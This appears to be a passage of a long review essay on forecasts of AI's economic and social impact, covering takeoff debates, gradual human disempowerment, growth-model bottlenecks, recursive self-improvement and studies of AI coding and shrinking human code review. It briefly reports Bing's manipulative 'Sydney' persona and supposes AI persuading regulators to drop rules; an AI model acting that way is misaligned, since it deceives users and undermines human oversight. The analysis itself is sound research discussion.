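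Its answer is that laboratories with superintelligence could use it to overcome the remaining obstacles, for instance by "influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape". This assumes that the AI is already powerful enough to change institutions, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt. Separate evidence that AI will become that capable could support the assumption, but the surveys of doctors and lawyers do not provide it. Some obstacles would also be harder to remove than others. An AI might lobby officials to approve a permit quickly, but it could not speed up a long clinical trial unless regulators accepted some other kind of evidence.

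The AI Futures Project has a better argument about learning. Narayanan and Kapoor had cited the two decades that self-driving cars needed to learn from real roads. The group replies that some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours, so the delay may reflect how inefficiently today's AI learns. A commenter on the essay objects that teenagers may start with abilities that evolution gave them, which would make the comparison misleading. Even if a future AI learned to drive in twenty hours, its maker would still have to convince regulators and passengers that it was safe.

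### Replies and common ground

Narayanan and Kapoor responded that Alexander's essay "mostly talks past us". He treats self-improvement as the central question, but they think the important limits lie outside AI systems, so an AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. They add that many of these limits *should* be external.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish between people learning to use a tool and changes that require collective action. A lawyer can start using a chatbot today, but changing who is liable for its mistakes may take a new law. Air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the harm from failing to modernise it is obvious. Individual habits can be slow to change too. They report that hardly anyone was using OpenAI's "thinking" models nearly a year after their release. Use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically,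 so a better product can sometimes remove a barrier quickly.

Their most telling evidence is a forecast Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 of what 2026 would look like. They call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but say that those about its social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction. He conceded the second point in a discussion with one of them.

External limits on AI depend on the people who enforce them. If an AI could persuade regulators to abandon a rule, the rule would not hold it back for long. The disagreement about red tape therefore depends partly on whether Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the limits of AI persuasion.

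In November 2025 members of the two groups published a joint statement in *Asterisk*, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything they do, but faster and more cheaply. Both groups agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. They expect industries to hand over tasks gradually, as companies come to trust AI and build new ways of working around it, and think people whose tasks it takes over will probably be able to move to others. This is a notable concession from the *AI 2027* side, whose earlier essay had called AI abnormal already. A footnote in the statement adds that AI might stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI.

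Narayanan and Kapoor concede in return that their view will have failed if somebody develops and deploys strong AGI within a decade. They do not expect this, because they think such a system would have to learn from the real world and could not be developed in a laboratory alone. The three *AI 2027* authors give median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI in the statement. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

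The groups struggled to identify evidence that would settle the matter soon. Asterisk reports that some of them spent two days at a workshop in July 2025 looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and found none. Both groups thought AI might match or beat experts on nearly all existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, yet still sometimes fail to book a flight in 2029, so neither record scores nor silly mistakes would be strong evidence for either side. They also agreed that current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decision-making.

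Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a later essay in which the AI Futures Project calls for delaying superintelligence until 2040, so that the world is ready for it. The group proposes slowing research, making laboratories more open and spreading power among more companies and countries. It evidently thinks AI will outrun institutions only if governments let it.

### Institutions that need people

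*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people to function. If AI takes over more of what people contribute, these systems may drift away from what people want, even if every AI does as it is told. The danger it describes requires no superintelligence, sudden jump or plot by AI systems.

People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company, but also simply because the systems depend on their labour and thinking. Kulveit and colleagues consider the second kind of influence more important but easier to overlook, because nobody has ever lived in a society without it.

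In the United States, workers receive about 60 per cent of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of output. Companies produce coffee because people want it and can pay for it, and most people can pay because they work. If AI did most of the work, workers would earn less, and companies would have less reason to make what workers want. Competition would also push companies to hand decisions to AI, since a company that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. People would stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, which would speed up the change further.

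Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so a belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. The argument about culture is that AI systems could remove this limit on harmful ideas by writing, recommending and eventually reading most material. An early example is "Sydney", a hostile and manipulative character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in 2023. Users and journalists published their conversations with it, which became training material for later models. Other companies' models could then imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, but the character had spread partly because models could easily reproduce it.

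States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which has given even autocratic governments reasons to educate them and sometimes to grant them rights. Police officers can also refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by AI profits to a *rentier state*, which gets most of its income from sources such as oil and so depends less on its citizens.

If AI companies replaced workers as a government's main source of tax revenue, workers could still legally strike, but the government would have much less reason to listen to them. Suppose taxes on workers' wages and spending provide 80 per cent of a government's revenue. If half of the workers strike, the government loses 40 per cent of its revenue while the strike lasts. If AI companies later pay most of the taxes and workers provide only 10 per cent of revenue, the same strike costs the government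 5 per cent.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than ever but have little say in what happens. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Early signs might be reassuring. In a simple model the researchers use as an illustration, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

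### How the changes reinforce one another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, the state and public opinion can influence one another in ways that work against people, even if one might expect the state to restrain the economy or public opinion to restrain the state. Tobacco companies, for instance, used their money for decades to sway both governments and public attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing workers could likewise pay for lobbying and advertising that make further replacement easier.

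Repairing one system may also put more strain on another. If AI takes people's jobs, the government could tax AI companies and give everyone an income. People would then depend for their living on a state that no longer needed their taxes. *Position* (2026) proposes a tax on the tokens, or units of text, that AI models process, and urges governments to pass it before they lose the incentive to care for their citizens. The tax could protect people's incomes, but it would also create the kind of state revenue that worries Kulveit and colleagues. They too recommend taxing AI revenue, but they regard measures that limit AI's influence mostly as stopgaps and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

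*Gradual Disempowerment* does not say that one system must fail first. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that culture fails first, because it is where people form the values they use to govern everything else. The paper cites as evidence that social media algorithms have radicalised politics and shifted elections. Researchers still dispute how much harm those algorithms have done, so this is weak evidence for putting culture first.

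### Objections

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that *Gradual Disempowerment* treats people too much as onlookers. It includes feedback loops that make matters worse but none that slow the process. Yet people have often organised against disruptive technology. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers did so in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike partly over AI in 2023. Jedlička adds that many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled and may be better at organising than earlier protesters.

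He also doubts that the change would be uniform. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls both AI and the economy. He therefore expects countries to take different paths, whereas Kulveit and colleagues write of a "global and permanent" loss of influence.

Kulveit and colleagues anticipated some of this. They argue that AI could help governments predict and stop protests, and that countries which hold back would fall behind, so the most powerful economies would be those where people have the least influence. Jedlička is right that they say little about how such conflicts would unfold. But resistance does not always protect people, and he notes himself that the direct impact of the machine-breakers was often short-lived. The argument from competition is also uncertain, since several European countries have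 kept long holidays and strict labour laws for decades despite competing with countries that have neither.

In its comparison with oil states, *Position* claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are fairly rich and provide many public services. Their citizens are better examples of people with material comfort but little political power. Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil and remains one, shows that oil revenue need not weaken citizens' influence. But Norwegians still do most of the country's work, so Norway doesn't show what happens when a state hardly needs its people.

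Some people may hope to keep their influence by owning shares in AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which owned enormous wealth at the start of the industrial revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs. The example shows that ownership does not guarantee lasting power, although the aristocrats lost theirs to other people rather than to machines.

Showing that people would lose influence permanently is also harder than showing that they would lose some of it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that permanent disempowerment requires both losing influence and never again having a realistic way to restore it. Dependence alone is not enough, since people depend on electricity grids but a parliament can still change who runs them. *Gradual Disempowerment* explains in detail why influence might decline, but its case for irreversibility relies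 more on speculation about AI-run police, incomprehensible laws and powerful companies.

### Early evidence

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies a smaller version of the process by looking for patterns of disempowerment in people's real use of language models. It argues that workers will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If such teams are more efficient but their work reflects people's values less well, that kind of work could become dominant while people are still nominally doing it. The study observes how individuals use AI, so its claims about whole economies are inferences.

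*The enrichment paradox* (2026) models how people lose skills when they rely on AI. In the model, people keep their skills until AI capability reaches about 0.85 on the model's scale. Beyond that, they quickly become dependent and recover very slowly. They keep most of their skill if they do a fifth of tasks without AI, and occasional AI failures help by forcing them to practise. The paper cites a finding that doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies for 12 weeks detected growths at a 21 per cent lower rate once the AI was removed. This finding is evidence of skill loss, but not of the model's threshold.

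In a survey reported in Today's Hospitalist's *physician use of ai doubled since 2023*, 70 per cent of doctors were concerned about trainees losing skills, 40 per cent about their colleagues and 28 per cent about themselves. But people could keep all their skills through regular practice and still lose bargaining power because employers no longer needed to pay for those skills.

### Why the forecast becomes too optimistic

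Buterin argued that *AI 2027* overestimates harm because it leaves out improvements in defences. Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to expect the opposite error. AI could weaken the incentives that lead courts, elections and trade unions to protect people, so a forecaster who assumes these institutions will protect people as well as they do today may underestimate harm.

A forecaster might expect AI to replace most office workers by 2045 and assume that governments will support them generously, because governments today fear angry voters and need a healthy workforce. But by 2045 a government might get its revenue from AI companies and use AI to run its offices and police. It could still hold elections and pay benefits, but it would risk less by cutting those benefits than a government does today. The forecast could be right that AI would replace the workers and that benefits would still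 exist, yet wrong about how much people would receive.

The same forecaster could make both errors. Companies can repair software within days, so a forecast of next year's hacking damage may be too high. The need for workers and taxpayers would probably decline over decades, so a forecast of people's political influence in 2050 may be far too high. The slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor expect would give people longer to notice the decline, but the extra time would help only if they used it to secure forms of influence that do not depend on anyone needing their work.

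## Whether slow steps limit the total effect

Several of the arguments so far depend on a slow step. Narayanan and Kapoor point to clinical trials and driving on real roads, and Yudkowsky points to vaccine approval. Everyone agrees that such steps exist, but they disagree about how much these steps slow everything else.

Suppose a project has ten consecutive stages that each take a month. If AI makes nine of them instant, the project still takes a month. That is ten times faster than before, but no improvement in the AI can make the project any faster while the tenth stage takes that long. Narayanan's estimate of how much instant coding would speed up software projects uses the same arithmetic.

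This assumes that the tenth stage takes as long as before. But if a separate team used to work on each stage, nine teams are now free to help with the tenth. If all ten teams together finish it ten times sooner, the project runs a hundred times faster. Not all work can be divided this way. Ten teams can inspect a bridge more quickly than one, but a two-year drug trial takes two years however many doctors run it.

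### The ceiling in the production function

Economists often study bottlenecks with a *constant-elasticity production function*, a formula that turns the amounts of separate tasks into total output. For ten equally important tasks, with y₁ to y₁₀ for the amount of each, total output is

Y = [(y₁^ρ + y₂^ρ + … + y₁₀^ρ) / 10]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If the price of one task rises by 1 per cent relative to another, firms cut their relative use of it by σ per cent. When σ is 0, firms need the tasks in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. When σ is above 1, they can do without any single task.

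When σ is below 1, ρ is negative. A huge number raised to a negative power is almost zero, so the term for a task that AI performs in unlimited amounts drops out of the sum. The terms for the other tasks remain and limit Y. When σ is 1 or more, unlimited amounts of even one task make Y unlimited.

When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1. Suppose ten workers do one task each, so that every amount is 1 and output is 1. AI then takes over nine of the tasks with unlimited computing. If the tenth worker carries on alone, output rises to (1/10)^(−1), or 10. If all ten workers move to the last task, its amount rises to 10 and output rises to (1/100)^(−1), or 100. These results match those for the ten-stage project because the average speed of a sequence of stages follows this formula with σ at 0.5.

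Tadepalli (2026) proves in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that even unlimited computing cannot raise output above L(1−α)^(−1/(1−σ)). Here L is what people produce without AI, α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, assumed to be below 1. If people stay in their old tasks, the limit is L(1−α)^(−σ/(1−σ)).

| σ | Highest output with 90% of tasks automated, people stay put | The same, people move |
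|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.61 | 37 times | 370 times |
| 0.75 | 1,000 times | 10,000 times |

In every row, moving people to new tasks raises the ceiling tenfold. A forecaster who leaves everyone in their old tasks is therefore assuming a fixed background, which here removes nine-tenths of the possible gain. Assuming that everyone moves overstates the gain, since an accountant cannot become an electrician in a week. The choice of σ matters even more, because the ceiling rises by a factor of more than 300 between the top and bottom rows.

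### Weak links in the American economy

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, fit a model of this kind to American business since 1950. In the model, either a person or a machine can do a task, and a firm switches to the machine once it becomes cheaper. Because the two cost the same at the moment of the switch, the benefit comes only afterwards, as machines improve faster than people. Jones and Tonetti estimate that, across American business, machines' productivity at their tasks has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's.

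They also calculate that if machines had improved just as they did, but had never taken on a task that people still did in 1950, at least 87 per cent of productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened. So a forecaster in 1950 who predicted every improvement in machines, but assumed they would do only the tasks they already did, would have missed most of the growth. Factory owners made a similar mistake when they saw the electric motor as a better steam engine.

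The estimates depend on the share of tasks that had been automated, which no agency records. Jones and Tonetti therefore had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated each one by a given date. By this measure, the automated share for American business rose from 33 per cent in 1950 to 81 per cent in 2023. They rightly call this a "heroic measurement". If automation was half as fast, the estimate of 3.6 points falls to 0.1.

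Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. A review of earlier research puts substitution between capital and labour at about that figure, and other recent studies put it between 0.4 and 0.7. They treat all these estimates as upper limits on σ, because the estimates include firms' ability to automate further tasks, which σ leaves out. They also note that the share of American business income going to computers fell from about 4.3 per cent in the dot-com years to 3.0 per cent, although computing power grew enormously. If computers could easily replace other inputs, the share should have risen.

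With σ this low, even extreme automation of a fixed set of tasks adds little. Software accounts for about 2 per cent of American output, and performing its present tasks in unlimited amounts would raise output by less than 1 per cent. If AI did unlimited amounts of the work in half of all paid work, which makes up a third of the economy, the formula gives a gain of about 19 per cent (the paper prints 18). But this assumes the displaced workers stay idle. If they moved into the other half of paid work and did it as well as the people already there, the formula gives about 48 per cent.

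In their projections, Jones and Tonetti assume that automation speeds up research as well as production. New ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks, which produces more ideas. If machines keep improving as they have across American business, growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than with steady growth.

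The other projection assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry. Growth then exceeds 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some essential task. Income cannot actually be infinite, so the model breaks down at that point. This path also starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 per cent a year, about twice the actual rate, so the economy is already behind it.

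The number Φ summarises the feedback in the model. If Φ is above one, growth keeps accelerating without limit, and if it is below one, growth settles at a steady rate. Jones and Tonetti get 0.95 for American business and 2.06 for the computer industry. The first figure is so close to one that small changes could push it above. In their approximate formula for Φ, raising σ alone from 0.3 to 0.5 gives about 1.3 for American business. Yet their rough formula for timing would then put the explosion more than 160 years away, so growth could eventually explode without anyone alive today noticing.

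The estimate of machines' lead is still changing. The February abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), put it at no less than 5 points a year, using a slightly different definition. The March draft gives 3 as the minimum across industries. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) replies to a talk by Jones, whose fastest scenario has growth of 13 per cent by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 per cent by then, because he expects automation to come earlier than Jones does. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the gap between economists' growth forecasts and those of AI researchers to the weight economists give to weak links.

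Weak links may not slow AI's harms as they slow its benefits. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) points out that when a chain is only as strong as its weakest part, damage to one link can do great harm. AI must improve nearly every link to raise output greatly, but someone using it to attack the financial system may need to break only one. A forecaster who rightly expects AI's benefits to come slowly could therefore be wrong to infer that its dangers will too.

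### When the last links go

The ceiling on output rises as the set of tasks that only people can do shrinks. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5, output can rise at most 100-fold when AI can do 90 per cent of tasks, and 10,000-fold when it can do 99 per cent. Growth can therefore keep accelerating even if AI never does every task, provided that the remaining share shrinks fast enough and there is enough computing power to do the automated tasks.

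Jones and Tonetti show that long-run growth depends heavily on whether machines can do the last few per cent of tasks. If people must always do 3 per cent of tasks, growth eventually falls to about 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which people improve, but if machines eventually do everything, growth explodes. In the slower of their two projections, the two cases look the same for the next 75 years, so ordinary growth today is not evidence for either.

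In other models, the speed of automation matters more. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a literature review, describes a model by Davidson and co-authors in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models machines that learn from the data their own use generates. When tasks in this model depend closely on one another, automation spreads fast enough to outweigh the *Baumol effect*, in which slowly improving work takes up a growing share of spending as everything else gets cheaper. The owners of machines then receive a growing share of income.

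Physical work may be the hardest to automate. Under the strict definition in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), a task is a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the amount of that task, or the value of each extra unit of it, also grows without limit. If computing is limited, people may keep doing physical work because automating it costs too much. If computing is unlimited, the argument for lasting human work holds only if there is at least one essential physical task that no amount of computing can automate. Nobody has identified a task that certainly meets this condition. Jones and Tonetti give caring for a confused patient at night as an example of work likely to stay with people for decades, which is a much weaker claim.

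### Feedback inside AI research

Slow steps in AI research matter more to the dispute over takeoff than those in any other field. If AI systems speed up the building of better ones, AI progress might accelerate by itself while the rest of the economy changes little.

Tadepalli applies the production function to this research, with the number of researchers and the amount of computing fixed. AI must then improve in two ways. It must become able to do a larger share of research tasks, or people will hold up the work, and it must produce more research from the same chips. If, for example, the available chips can do nine times as much research as the staff, total research can reach at most ten times its original level, even if AI can do nearly every task.

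Each round of progress also makes the next harder, because researchers find the easy ideas first. For progress to accelerate, efficiency and the ceiling set by the remaining human tasks must both more than double each time cumulative research effort doubles. Tadepalli estimates 1.07 doublings for efficiency (95 per cent interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for the ceiling (0.60 to 8.22). In simulations that draw the uncertain inputs at random, both conditions hold 49 per cent of the time. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as the probability of an explosion.

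To estimate the ceiling, Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every research task below some length and none above it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by the hours a skilled person would need, and finds the length at which a model has a 50 per cent chance of success. On Tadepalli's assumption, each doubling of this length automates about 60 per cent of the remaining human work. The assumption is strong, because deciding which experiment to run may take a researcher ten minutes and still be harder for AI than a week of programming. If judgement of this kind stays with people, the ceiling will rise more slowly than the measurements suggest.

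Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, test for a *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI keeps speeding up its own progress without any more researchers or chips. They multiply three quantities:

- how much algorithms improve when research effort grows;
- how much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable;
- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve.

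If the product is above one, progress accelerates by itself. The paper measures capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. With the paper's values of 1 and 6.5 for the first and last quantities, progress accelerates by itself only if each additional point on the index raises research effort by at least 15 per cent.

The best available estimate is a productivity gain of about 9 per cent a point. It comes from engineers at the AI company Anthropic, who reported getting four times as much done with AI after its models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an exaggeration, so they conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough. They also think it is strengthening, which an average over 16 points can hide. For example, if productivity doubled over the first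 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the recent gain would be about 19 per cent a point, above the threshold.

The threshold is uncertain. It is based on algorithms becoming three times as efficient each year, but Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate of tenfold. Using that estimate and changing nothing else lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, which the 9 per cent exceeds. The threshold could also be too low. OpenAI has reported that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding grew 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is growing faster than the calculation assumes, each unit of effort achieves less and the threshold is higher.

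Even a real acceleration might be brief. AI may improve one part of the training process until another part limits the whole process. If a piece of software already runs at half its maximum possible speed, AI can at most double its speed. Experiments may be another limit, since they used about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, while final training runs used 10 per cent. Additional AI researchers would compete for the same chips.

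The acceleration could also be narrow and, as Narayanan suggested, mostly improve abilities that are easy to test. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration. Rapid progress inside a laboratory would then do little for economic growth, though it could matter a great deal for hacking, where a program can immediately check whether an attack has worked.

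### Checking as the scarce step

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that as AI takes over more work, human checking will be the scarce step. The cost of automating a task falls as computing gets cheaper, but the cost of checking the result depends on people's time and experience, so the gap between what AI can do and what people can afford to check widens. They also use this to explain why chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code spread first, since a user can judge the result in seconds. Someone who lets an AI manage a pension may not know for twenty years whether it did well.

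The number of people able to check AI's work may also shrink. Junior staff learn by doing routine work, so firms that automate it train fewer future experts. Experienced staff turn their knowledge into training data for the systems that replace them. Using one AI to check another helps less than it seems to, because both may miss the same errors.

Firms can skip checking, unlike fitting a necessary part on an assembly line. Suppose AI writes 100 contracts a day for a company whose lawyers can read 20. The company can hire more lawyers, send out only 20 contracts, or send out all 100, leaving 80 unchecked. Hiring lawyers costs money, and sending out only 20 contracts limits output. Sending out all 100 raises output fivefold, but may also increase the number of costly mistakes. Catalini and colleagues expect competition to push firms towards this last choice, because a firm keeps the profits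 from unchecked work while other people bear much of the risk. They describe a possible "Hollow Economy", in which measured output soars but much of it is not what anybody wanted.

If this argument is right, a forecast that assumes people will go on checking work as carefully as they do today will underestimate both the output and the harm. But the argument is mostly theoretical, and it assumes that verification will stay expensive. Some checking is already automatic. A computer can confirm a mathematical proof much faster than a person can, and Buterin's hopes for software security depend partly on this. Liability law could also make it costly to skip checks. Code review in software firms is an early test, because code arrives faster but a person usually still has to approve it.

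### How hard each technology is to build

Growth models are also little help in predicting which inventions will arrive, or when. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, argues that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become, but rarely about how difficult particular technologies would be to develop. As an example, it quotes the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who expects superhuman AIs to produce molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that approach the speed of light within a year or two. Epoch AI finds it quite plausible that automated research would make AI much better very quickly, but doubts the further assumption that a shortage of brilliant workers is the main obstacle to every other invention.

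It proposes that researchers choose one technology and define it exactly, state what the AI can do and how many copies exist, and then estimate the time and resources needed. They could repeat the estimate assuming faster AIs or more robots. Epoch AI knows of only one public study of this kind. That study found that an economy with abundant robot labour could double a simple solar power system in weeks. It does not estimate how long it would take to get the robots.

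Epoch AI answers the objection that nobody can predict technology so far ahead by citing Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before one reached space. It admits that it chose examples of successful predictions. Forecasters can also estimate the least a superintelligence could do, even if they cannot guess what it would do. If a billion AIs as good as the best human experts could build something within a few years, a billion cleverer ones could too. If the expert-level AIs could not, the remaining dispute is about what the extra intelligence would add.

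Estimates like these would bear directly on the argument between Buterin and Kokotajlo. Safety depends on the order in which technologies arrive, which can't be inferred from a growth rate. If the economy grew by 30 per cent a year, air filters could still arrive long before new biological weapons, or long after.

### The numbers that decide the answer

Different parameters matter for different questions. σ is decisive for the gain from automating a fixed set of tasks. The share of tasks that machines can never do matters most in the very long run. For feedback inside AI research, Tadepalli finds that learning σ exactly would remove only 2 per cent of the uncertainty about an explosion, while learning the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent.

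| Quantity | Values in use | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution between tasks, σ | 0.3 in Jones and Tonetti; 0.61 in Tadepalli, with a range of 0 to 0.83 | Mostly inferred from data on capital and labour, not tasks |
| Share of tasks that machines can never do | 3 per cent or none in Jones and Tonetti | Chosen to illustrate the possibilities |
| Yearly gain in AI efficiency | From 9 per cent to more than threefold in Tadepalli's sources | Different methods, periods and kinds of computing |
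| Research effort gained per capability point | About 9 per cent in Cunningham and colleagues | Relies on staff judging their own productivity |
| Substitution between researchers and experimental computing | From none to easy | Existing studies are inconclusive |

Better data exist for some of these, but the AI companies hold them. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for how much laboratories spend on running AI for their own research. The ideal experiment would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing, but it would be expensive. A cheaper method is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the computing, and with both. If doubling either one alone would help little but doubling both would help a lot, each limits the benefit of adding more of the other. A laboratory with many AI researchers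 would then still be limited by its supply of chips.

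## How far organisations have absorbed AI

If weak links matter as much as they do in the growth models, a large gain in one task should lead to a smaller gain in the finished product. Software is a good place to test this, because programmers adopted AI early and leave a dated record of most of their work. A programmer writes lines of code, saves them in batches called *commits*, and then opens a *pull request*, a proposed change that colleagues can inspect before it joins the main version. From time to time, the team packages the result as a *release* for users.

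### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business-software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers wrote an average of 21.2 pull requests a month each in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

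Some of that rise might have happened without AI. The researchers therefore compared each developer's output before and after first using an AI tool, and subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. By this estimate, AI raised output by about 46 per cent at the company's April 2026 level of use. Developers gained only about 12 per cent when they started using the tools, and the rest came as they used them more. Two other statistical methods gave average gains of only 14 and 18 per cent, neither statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The researchers think these methods attribute too much of the steep rise in early 2026 to general changes over time rather than to AI. The evidence that AI raised output is therefore much stronger than the evidence for how much it did.

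The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers did not meet their public target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The company was an unusually favourable place for AI, with unlimited tool budgets and a lot of new code. AI raised output by about 44 per cent in projects the company had started since 2022, but by 12 per cent in older ones, a gain that could have been chance. He and his colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for the industry.

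The company's developers produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. People also commented less often on the pull requests they did review, and the share of all pull requests with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent.

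Catalini and colleagues had predicted that firms would skip checks when AI produced more than their reviewers could handle, but this company mostly handed the checks to another machine. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The share reversed is a poor measure of slower damage, such as code that nobody at the company understands well enough to repair in three years.

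Public projects show a similar pattern, though their records are less complete. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 61 per cent of the pull requests that AI agents wrote for popular projects had no recorded review, but maintainers may have read some of them without commenting. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers, and finds less human review as signs of AI use increase. By the end of the period, 17 per cent of pull requests contained traces of AI-written code. People typically reviewed these less often than other pull requests, but the gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it.

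### From code to users

A merged pull request is only an intermediate product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) also followed the later stages. They combined the public records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, with Microsoft's data on who used its AI tools. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been active on the same date a year earlier. Non-adopters from the same year would have been a worse comparison, because many probably used AI without leaving a public trace.

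The table shows how much more developers produced 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, when the first burst of experimenting was over. Autocomplete suggests code as a person types. A coding agent writes and edits code itself, alongside the developer or alone.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside a developer | All tools, including agents working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +1,630% |
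| Commits | +36% | +109% | +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | +30% |

The last column sums effects that the researchers estimated separately, partly on different developers, so no single group increased its commits by 180 per cent. Agents working alone add nothing to the bottom row because they cannot publish a release.

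Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the human work at each stage. People still have to fit the new code into the project, review it and decide when it is ready to publish. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and this human effort, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy. They call the estimate suggestive because it is based only on autocomplete and a highly simplified model. Agents raised the number of pull requests by more than the model predicted, apparently because they do some of the later work as well as writing code. As agents improve, the human work that limits output may therefore shift to later stages.

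Programmers often try a new tool just before a busy period, which could make any tool look effective. To check for this, the researchers applied the same method to Docker, a popular non-AI tool for packaging software. Months later, Docker's adopters were making 23 per cent more commits, while adopters of agents that work alongside a developer were making 109 per cent more. Docker's effects at the other stages were also much smaller than those of AI, so busy periods explain only a small part of the results.

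The choice of units may explain some of the shrinkage. A team that publishes a release every Friday will show no gain in releases, even if each one contains twice as many improvements. Demirer and colleagues avoided this problem by counting users of apps and browser extensions. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, and the number of new Chrome extensions more than doubled from its 2023 level. But total use of each month's new products in their first three months did not rise in Apple's, Google's or Chrome's store.

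Demirer and colleagues also considered whether people might use the same number of apps but find ones that suit them better. They reject this because a growing share of new apps find almost no audience. On the iPhone, the share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 per cent. This evidence is weaker than they suggest, because if the number of new apps doubles while the share that reach ten ratings falls from 21 to 14 per cent, a third more apps reach ten ratings. The flat totals are more convincing, but they may reflect people's limited time for apps as well as poor quality. They also exclude the software that companies write for themselves, where much of the benefit could be.

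### Inside the laboratories

The AI Futures Project argued that the boldest adopters matter most, and the AI laboratories are among the boldest. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025. Alphabet has reported that AI generates half of the new code at Google. Both figures come from companies that sell AI, and nobody outside those companies has checked them.

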